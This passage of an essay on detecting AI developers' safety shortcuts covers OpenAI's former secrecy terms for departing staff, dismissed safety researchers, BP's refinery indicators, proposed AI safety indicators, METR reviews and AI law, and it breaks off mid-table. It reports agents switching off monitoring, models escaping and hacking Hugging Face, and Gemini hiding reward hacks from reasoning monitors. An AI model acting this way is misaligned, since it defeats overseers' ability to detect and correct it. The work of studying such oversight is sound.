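An employee who does recognise a shortcut can tell people outside the company, unless the penalty is too severe. Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all the equity they had already earned, likely worth millions of dollars. Willison (2024) quotes the passage in which Vox revealed these terms.

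About a week later OpenAI apologised. It told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, and it released them from their non-disparagement agreements unless those were mutual, according to NBC Los Angeles. Sam Altman wrote that he hadn't known about the equity provision and should have, in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then published leaked documents that cast doubt on his claim, including one from April 2023 with his signature, as Business Insider reported. The signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. Although OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the threat of losing it could still keep former employees from criticising the company.

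OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement barred former employees from mentioning it, which made its effects harder to see. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online essay, hundreds of former employees couldn't criticise the company, and most other people, including many current staff, didn't realise this. Outsiders who heard no complaints couldn't tell whether all was well or nobody was free to talk. The essay compares the agreement to secret government warrants. Some websites got round the secrecy by stating that they had never received a warrant and deleting the statement if they did. Former employees could similarly announce that they were free to criticise OpenAI, but few had done so when the essay appeared.

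OpenAI launched GPT-4 and did almost all its pre-launch testing of GPT-4o while these terms were in force. The terms may be one reason so many accounts of that period come from anonymous sources.

#### David Robinson's resignation

In October 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in an Atlantic essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to The Indian Express. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary. He attributed this to "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, Mint reported.

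Robinson called for AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, he said that, as far as he knew, he had never worked with anyone at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking, and he wanted it in place before anyone builds much more capable systems.

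OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Its decisions in August and September 2026 support the claim about pauses. OpenAI also said it was working with more outside evaluators and catching bad behaviour earlier in training. Josh Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct", but thought the company's practices had become inadequate only in the past year, as models improved.

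Robinson also objected to OpenAI's reliance on iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. Miles Brundage, another former OpenAI safety leader, regretted helping to spread the idea. He still thought companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but he objected to releasing products with known flaws, which gets them out sooner without teaching anyone anything. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon answered that iterative deployment had been "a massive success", and that if models are now too dangerous to scale much further, OpenAI will have learned this through iterative deployment. Roon's defense is reasonable for unknown faults, but OpenAI's return to an older, still flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 looks more like what Brundage described.

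Few people are better placed than Robinson to judge how carefully OpenAI prepared its launches, but he described the problem as cultural, and a general lack of care is not evidence that the company dropped any particular test. His first remedy may also be less effective than it sounds. Boeing had plenty of people who knew how to make aircraft safe, and its managers still approved MCAS.

#### Three dismissed researchers

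OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on October 1, 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. All three had raised concerns about new model designs that could make a model's reasoning harder for people to read.

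The dismissals followed an internal leak investigation. On September 1, the news site The Information had published an article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's security team suspected the researchers of passing secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, who had been chief scientist at Redwood Research that summer. The team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. Greenblatt denies that he was the source of any leak to The Information.

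OpenAI says the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said its investigation found a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything the researchers had described, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). It added that Signal wasn't an approved channel, but using it wasn't the only reason for the firings. OpenAI withheld details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

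The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI had told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared.

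OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. Wang said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, had recently opened one sensitive message by mistake, and had reported it immediately. A spokeswoman later said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

Outsiders can't settle this from what the two sides have published. Companies with valuable secrets normally investigate leaks, and the timing doesn't prove retaliation. But OpenAI is asking the public to trust a finding it won't describe. A similar dispute followed in 2024, when OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document.

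Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, the dismissals affect the colleagues who remain. Korbak says some are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. This account is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute, but it is plausible, since people who don't know what is allowed tend to avoid anything that might not be. In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to set clear rules on working with outside organisations and to keep its plans for outside assessors and its ability to monitor models. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. In November it named METR as one of its assessors, so Korbak's fear that it would use the dismissals to pull back from METR has not come true.

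Before the dismissals, OpenAI's staff had been outspoken. In posts collected by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does but very happy to be allowed to say so. Wang had signed a petition for slower AI development along with 1,385 others, by her guess 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier developers. These are general opinions, but revealing a shortcut means disclosing something specific, such as a test plan, a schedule or an internal message, which a company is much more likely to treat as confidential. Even where the law protects whistleblowers, employees have to judge whether that protection will apply to them before they disclose anything.

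### Why companies publish damaging reports

AI companies disclose some of their safety problems. In August 2026, OpenAI revealed that it had missed warnings for seven weeks before the breach. In October it disclosed that agents used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have also reported incidents.

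Companies don't always have much choice about whether a failure becomes public. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, and the model that posted to GitHub used a public page. Once a victim or a stranger knows part of what happened, a company can gain by disclosing the rest itself. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for the world and promised to invest more in safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Barkett and colleagues note that for some developers, talking about safety has become part of their commercial identity.

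OpenAI published the message board that staff saw in May and the alert in June before anyone forced it to, which is the best evidence against the view that companies hide whatever they can. Outsiders would probably not have learned of either otherwise. However, METR was involved and officials were asking questions when OpenAI published them, so it may have expected the facts to come out eventually.

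However, incident reports mostly describe what a model did and give much less information about what the company left out beforehand and why. OpenAI has not explained the June decision, for instance, and the public learned of the employees' emails about monitoring from a newspaper. Anthropic has sometimes been more open, as when it disclosed that Apollo Research had only a short time to test Claude Opus 4.6.

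California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, thinks OpenAI has disclosed far too little. He opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and sued on November 16, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of.

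No court has tested these allegations. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack, but OpenAI has said publicly that activity in its own network alerted it. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. He said the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer has found.

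The lawsuit may also make other developers more reluctant to publish. Bonta cites OpenAI's October and November disclosures as evidence against it, much as the plaintiffs in the GPT-4o cases quote its admission about flattery. A company that looks harder for incidents will also have more to report. Suppose one developer has 100 incidents and detects 80% of them, while another has 200 and detects 20%. If both publish everything they find, the first reports 80 incidents and the second reports 40.

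## Which measurements could reveal a shortcut before harm is done?

A count of incidents is a lagging indicator because it measures harm that has already happened. A leading indicator measures the state of the safety work, such as the share of inspections finished by their due date, so it can change while there is still time to prevent harm. Oil companies began to take the difference seriously after an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, in 2005.

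### The refinery with the "best ever" injury rate

On March 23, 2005, workers at a BP refinery restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped in flammable liquid without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed, shot out of a tall stack and evaporated into a cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around trailers that BP had placed nearby. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, concluded in 2007 that the way BP measured safety was one underlying cause.

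BP's managers watched the personal injury rate, the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers each year. Most such injuries come from falls and similar mishaps, so a site can improve its rate with handrails and seat belts while its pipes corrode. BP's version also counted a death the same as any other injury. In July 2004 the refinery told a visiting BP executive that its rate was the "best ever".

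BP had other figures that pointed the opposite way. Leaks and other releases of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over the same period, the share of process-safety tasks that staff had closed fell from 95% to 79%, against a target of 90%. By the end of 2004, the site had completed only a third of the fixes recommended in its incident investigations. In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over five years, the liquid rose above the gauge's range and operators didn't report it. The 2005 safety plan warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

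Senior executives considered stepping in but didn't, because the injury rate had improved. They had asked the refinery to cut its budget by 25% for 2005, and its manager got less than half of the money restored. Consultants who surveyed the staff shortly before the explosion said such savings were tempting because injuries counted against managers straight away, whereas the consequences of neglected equipment might come "on someone else's watch".

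Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, BP and its rig operator, Transocean, again focused on injury rates rather than on the dangers of drilling, according to CSB findings reported in Insurance Journal (2012). A CSB investigator saw an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City.

### What the oil industry measures now

According to CSB's *Status Change Summary*, BP had collected some of the right data but hadn't used it systematically, and the industry had no standard indicators. The CSB therefore asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association, and the refinery workers' union to develop some. An industry body had already started, and its December 2007 definitions became an API standard in April 2010, according to CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics*.

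The current edition of API's *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2021) sorts indicators into four tiers. Tier 1 counts major incidents and Tier 2 less severe ones, according to AIChE's *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators*. Tier 3 counts challenges to safety systems, and Tier 4 counts lapses in operating discipline. Tiers 3 and 4 serve as leading indicators because small failures are expected to become more frequent before a large one.

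API considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for nationwide public reporting and intends Tiers 3 and 4 for use inside each plant, so the public mostly sees the lagging indicators. Publishing the others has drawbacks, since lapses in discipline are hard to compare between plants and a company that had to publish them might record fewer. But without them, a refinery's neighbours can't use the standard to learn that its safety work is getting worse.

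### Do leading indicators predict accidents?

The evidence linking leading indicators to better safety outcomes is suggestive but weak. *Scoping Review of the Effectiveness of Leading Indicators for Improving Safety Outcomes* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) found 48 studies that compared leading indicators with later injuries, accidents or similar outcomes. In 27 of them, at least some leading indicators were associated with better outcomes. The effect was unclear in 20, and one found no effect.

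All 48 studies were observational, so they can't show that better indicator values caused the improvement. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues judged 41 of them to have a moderate or high risk of bias. One of the two studies that looked specifically at audits and inspections found no relationship with safety outcomes. Many of the studies also used injuries as the outcome, the same measure that misled BP.

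There is even less evidence on major accidents. In *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?*, Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019) found little published empirical research and questioned the link between many industrial indicators and accidents. They also noted that nobody had yet demonstrated the expected connection between leading and lagging indicators.

Part of the trouble is that disasters are rare. If one refinery in 100 has a major explosion each year, researchers who follow 50 refineries for four years should expect only two explosions, which is too few to learn much about how to predict them.

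AI developers have even less data, so nobody can yet turn an indicator value into a probability of harm. But an indicator can help a reviewer find safety shortcuts even if it can't predict accidents. At Texas City, the falling share of closed tasks was direct evidence that staff were leaving safety work undone, whether or not an explosion followed.

### Ten indicators for AI development

No developer publishes all of the indicators proposed below. They cover the steps where a developer can take a shortcut, from testing to publication.

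| Indicator | How to compute it | Who holds the data | How a company could game it | Can outsiders see it today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days from final version to release | Release date minus the date of the last change to the model | Developer, sometimes outside testers | Freeze the model early, then change its instructions or filters | Rarely |
| Share of tests run on the final version | Tests run on the released version, divided by all reported tests | Developer | Rerun the cheap tests and skip the expensive ones | Sometimes |
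| Sample size and effort per test | Independent scenarios, attempts per task, staff hours and computing | Developer | Pad the sample with reworded copies | Sometimes |
| Outside tester-days | For each organisation, testers times working days with access, then add these up | Developer and testers | Grant long access with a low usage limit | Dates sometimes, numbers of testers rarely |
| Serious findings open at launch | Serious faults that staff or testers reported and nobody has fixed and retested | Developer | Downgrade a fault, or close it without a retest | Rarely |
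| Exceptions to the company's own rules | Waivers, missed deadlines and skipped steps since the last release | Developer | Rewrite the rule | Rarely |
| Share of model activity monitored | Monitored hours divided by all hours, separately for training, tests, internal use and customers | Developer | Report one average, or count a weak monitor | Sometimes |
| Time from alert to stop | Time from an alert to a pause, or to proof that the alert was false | Developer | Leave out the alerts that staff dismissed | Usually only after an incident |
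| Safety share of staff and computing | Safety staff and computing, each divided by the company's total for research and development | Developer | Relabel other work as safety | Rarely |
| Delay of the system card | Publication date minus release date | Anyone | Publish a thin card on time | Yes |

Outsiders can reliably compute only the last of these, and it is probably the least informative. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that an AI governance expert called Google's late model card "meager" and "worrisome". If Google had published the same card on launch day, the delay would have been zero, but readers would have learned no more.

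A long safety report can still be unclear. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to 217 pages. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed the length but often couldn't tell what the scores meant. He also complained that the report switches which older model it compares Argon with, so that Argon always comes out ahead.

If a developer is candid, its system card can show what share of the tests it ran on the final version. For example, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) discloses that the company ran all the reported tests on a "near-final release checkpoint", so strictly speaking the share is zero. Whether this matters depends on what xAI changed afterwards, so a useful card would also date the tested version and describe the later changes.

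Most of the other indicators need carefully chosen denominators. A developer that finds 20 serious faults and fixes 18 has two still open, while one that finds a single fault and leaves it unfixed has only one, but the first may well have done more safety work. A reviewer should therefore ask how many faults were found as well as how many remain open. Comparing each release with a fixed earlier one also helps, because small cuts to safety work at every release are hard to see from one release to the next.

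### Two releases with the same results

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, releases one model in spring and another in autumn. Both system cards report no harmful answers in the company's main misuse test and no successes on its hacking tasks, but the company's internal records differ.

| Indicator | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Days from final version to release | 30 | 6 |
| Share of tests run on the final version | 80% | 25% |
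| Conversations in the misuse test | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Attempts per hacking task | 10 | 2 |
| Outside tester-days | 120 | 24 |
| Serious findings, open / total | 1 / 12 | 7 / 9 |
| Exceptions to the company's own rules | 0 | 2 |
| Share of internal activity monitored | 90% | 90% |
| Typical time from alert to stop | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Safety share of computing | 6% | 6% |
| Delay of the system card | 0 days | 0 days |

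If the shares in the second row apply to the misuse test, Larkfield held 24,000 conversations with the final spring model and 750 with the final autumn one. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0125% for spring and 0.4% for autumn, which is 32 times as high.

A reviewer can also work out how much each result should change their estimate of the chance of a fault. Suppose the reviewer initially gave each model a 10% chance of having a fault that appears in one conversation out of 1,000. Passing the spring test practically rules out that fault. A faulty autumn model would still pass about 47% of the time, so a pass should lower the estimate only to about 5%. If a model can solve a particular hacking task in 10% of its attempts, Larkfield had a 65% chance of finding that out in spring and a 19% chance in autumn.

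This means that Larkfield knows less about the autumn model than about the spring one, not that the autumn model is more dangerous. There could be an innocent reason. For example, if the autumn model was a small update and the company relied on its spring results, fewer new tests might be enough.

The open findings and the exceptions are harder to explain away. Larkfield found fewer faults in autumn, as expected with less testing, but left most of them unfixed. An exception is a departure from the company's own standard, which is close to the definition of a safety shortcut. The reviewer should ask what the two exceptions were, who approved them and when. If a manager waived the last round of red-teaming after the company had set the launch date, and gave the date as the reason, the waiver was a shortcut. If the autumn test plan never included that round, the reviewer should ask whether the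 deadline had already shaped the plan.

Someone with only the two system cards would see identical scores and no delay in either case. The two releases would still look the same if Larkfield also published its monitoring figures and the share of its computing used for safety.

### Would the indicators have moved before the two failures?

#### The GPT-4o update

Most of the ten measurements would probably have looked normal before OpenAI released its sycophantic update in April 2025. The test results were good, and a short system card and no days of outside testing would have been routine for an update that OpenAI considered subtle. Larger test samples wouldn't have helped, because none of the tests that counted toward the launch measured sycophancy.

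Sample sizes would have exposed the gap in testing only if OpenAI had listed every behaviour it wanted to prevent and given the sample size for each. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the list would have shown sycophancy with a sample size of zero. A table of completed tests would leave sycophancy out, so a reviewer should start from the risks rather than the tests.

The other candidate is the count of serious findings still unresolved at launch. Staff had told colleagues that the new version felt off. But under the rules of the time, a personality fault wasn't a reason to block a launch, so those in charge of the release would probably not have called it serious. The count would have risen only if the testers who raised a concern could also rate its severity. The count of exceptions would have stayed at zero because, on the published evidence, OpenAI broke none of its own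 rules.

#### The Hugging Face breach

Four of the indicators could not be measured in July 2026 because OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage. The model had no release date to count from, no final version, no system card and no period for outside testing.

The share of activity monitored could have given a warning, but only if it was broken down by type of work. OpenAI's monitors covered much of its other work but not the hacking evaluation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company monitors 95% of its other activity and none of its hacking tests, which make up 2% of the total. Its overall share is about 93%, which looks excellent, but a breakdown would show 0% for hacking tests, one of the company's most dangerous activities.

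The time from alert to stop is the measurement that best fits this case. An alert went off on June 27, and staff let the evaluation continue. By July 5, when the agents' activity led to a security incident, that alert would have been open for eight days. OpenAI's limit for its most serious alerts is now 30 minutes. But this alert would have been left out of the figures if OpenAI had timed only alerts that ended in a stop, or if the system had ranked it as minor.

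The measure of open findings would have changed even earlier if the team that saw models on the internet in May had recorded this in a shared list. The people who handled the July incident could then have checked that list.

Incident counts showed nothing during those weeks. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* dates the breach to July 11, which its editors inferred from Hugging Face's July 16 disclosure.

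This is an easy test for the indicators, because the two failures were already known when the list was drawn up. A fairer test would record the indicators at several developers and then wait to see whether failures follow. Researchers would also need to know how often an alert stays open for eight days without a failure following. If that happens every month, the indicator would still reveal sloppy work, but it would be a poor predictor of failure.

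### What the public scorecards measure

Outsiders who can't see the internal figures often turn to published rankings. These measure safety work, disclosure and model behaviour, and a company can do well on one and badly on another.

#### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of them. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. For the summer edition, it collected public documents until June 3, 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, using their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades.

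Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. In the previous edition, OpenAI got a C+, and xAI and DeepSeek each got a D.

The index mixes all three kinds of measurement. Its six indicators on risk assessment come closest to measuring safety work, since they cover topics such as tests for dangerous abilities, elicitation and outside testing before release. Four others are benchmarks of model behaviour. Many of the rest concern disclosure or public positions, and a company gets credit for answering the institute's survey. This breadth suits a general report card, but it makes the overall grade hard to interpret, because a better grade could mean more testing or just more paperwork.

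The index's panel ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment for its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. Evidence collection ended eight days after a team at OpenAI saw models reach the internet without permission, and about five weeks before the breach, so the panel couldn't have known about either event. The panel did advise OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. But a grade published twice a year and based largely on public documents can't detect a shortcut in a single evaluation.

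#### Transparency indices

Transparency indices measure only what companies disclose. The best known, the Foundation Model Transparency Index by Bommasani and colleagues, scores developers on their disclosure of 100 items of information. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. This is worrying for anyone who wants to check safety work, though it doesn't show that companies did less of it.

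In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies to see whether the companies publicly acknowledged AI risks. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk and only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Almost no company mentioned the danger of racing at the expense of safety. The sample left out several leading developers because they weren't listed on a stock exchange.

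Saeri and colleagues caution that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose it as a formality and do nothing, so such figures are an imperfect guide to what companies do. Publication can still change behaviour. They cite a study of British companies that had to start reporting their carbon emissions and then cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. Emissions are easier to measure than the thoroughness of a test, so a similar rule for AI might have less effect, or might improve companies' reports more than their safety practices.

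#### Measures of model behaviour

Some outside testers measure how models behave, regardless of what the developers disclose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to look for models cheating in its evaluations, and checks the monitor against examples that people have identified.

This has a clear advantage over the other scorecards because a company can't improve its result by publishing more documents. But it measures the model, not the work behind it, so a developer could get a low cheating rate through good training and still have tested its model hastily for other dangers.

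Such rates also depend on who or what counts the cases. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. A model that hides its cheating well will therefore score better than one that cheats openly, and a developer can accidentally produce a model that hides its cheating.

### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts here are the model's own, such as fooling the grader to get a high score instead of solving the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

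A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about cheating. The second option earns more reward because the model still gets the reward from cheating. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61% during the run, so anyone who used that figure to track cheating would have thought the training had succeeded.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report, which found that features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and that the share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by about 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

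In a comparable run that Google examined, the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, and the model went on mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the silence in the other run. The run was small and didn't contribute to any product, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models. Google uses the case to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

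The result also weakens one of the ten indicators. A company might monitor all of its models' activity by reading their reasoning and still miss a lot if the models can control what they write. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control of this kind, but nobody knew at its release because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. According to Mowshowitz, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it has a motive, though its performance on hard tasks suffers.

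Employees can respond to a target in much the same way. If a company pays managers to have few serious findings open at launch, the managers can fix the faults, call them minor or discourage people from reporting them. Staff at the Texas City refinery had a "check the box" habit of marking safety steps as complete when nobody had carried them out.

Leaving a measure out of the rewards also has a drawback. BP removed the closure of process-safety tasks from its bonus formula in 2003, and the refinery's process safety manager said the closure rate had fallen since. The change may have removed the only reason busy managers had to finish the tasks. But it isn't clear how much of the earlier 95% closure rate was real work and how much was tasks marked closed without being done, so the change may have harmed safety less than the fall in the rate suggests.

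A developer could keep the incentive and make cheating riskier by checking a random sample. Suppose one in ten of the findings that staff have marked as closed is not fixed. If people from outside the release team retest 20 at random, they have about an 88% chance of catching at least one. The retest takes up some of the time that the false closures saved, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to skip that too.

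## Can outside review and law bring shortcuts to light sooner?

Outside reviewers have less reason to skip a check because they don't have to meet the developer's launch date. In 2026, METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports three times and took part in an inquiry at OpenAI. Its level of access differed each time.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, partly because Anthropic relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", a minor mistake that made the survey look slightly more reassuring.

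In October, three METR researchers assessed the claim that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July, working only from the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much damage, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

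The internal report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, so the public learned that the evidence it had seen was too favourable, though not what the examples were.

METR got far more access for its third review, which looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic provided internal data over about 11 weeks, and METR's staff interviewed employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between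 March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is highly uncertain, ranging from roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's public risk report "overall understates" this acceleration. METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer that underestimates its own progress may put off safeguards it needs. The understatement could have been an honest misjudgement, since METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected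 from future models rather than what it had observed.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't judge whether it justified each redaction.

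Preparing for a review can also expose failures. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and reported three. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR's review noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company had relied on AI to run the July search partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. After the fourth incident was found, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

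Anthropic also disclosed in its August risk report that it had gone 11 months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security content. The gap affected its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons. This suggests that regular reports can reveal lapses that have caused no visible harm, at least if the company is candid.

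### What outsiders could investigate at OpenAI

Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms. The investigation covered June 26 to July 13 but concentrated on the final week. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and did not pay them. They could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. They reported that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

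The narrow scope probably hid more than the redactions did. The June 27 alert fell within the period the inquiry covered, but the investigators' task was to explain how the models behaved, not why staff let the test continue. OpenAI also excluded its investigation process, its planned fixes, earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to its own network. The investigators could therefore describe the harm in detail but reveal little about the safety work OpenAI had left undone.

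The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* criticises OpenAI for dictating these terms. OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers into its offices. Wijk and colleagues themselves thought the exercise set an excellent precedent, and OpenAI had no legal duty to let them in.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR called on AI companies in July to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely. Investigators would establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. To do this, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete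 transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thought a narrower one could make basic facts public sooner.

This proposal would expose some shortcuts, because an investigator who learns that a monitor was off will ask why. But most of METR's questions concern the model's motives and training. To find out whether a deadline contributed, investigators would also need test plans, schedules and staff messages about them.

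An investigation of this kind also starts only after an incident. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. The review didn't depend on a launch or an accident, so it could cover models that the companies might never release. It documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

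#### The November assessors

The four outside assessors that OpenAI named in November have more time than the Hugging Face investigators had. Apollo Research will have six people working at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

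A bigger obstacle to finding shortcuts could be the condition that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A log may show that a test didn't run, but perhaps only an employee knows why. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can at least say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but considers it a retreat from Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access.

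### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow SB 53 closely, takes effect on January 1, 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice.

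| Duty | Deadline | Who sees the result | Would it expose reduced safety work? |
|---|---|---|---|
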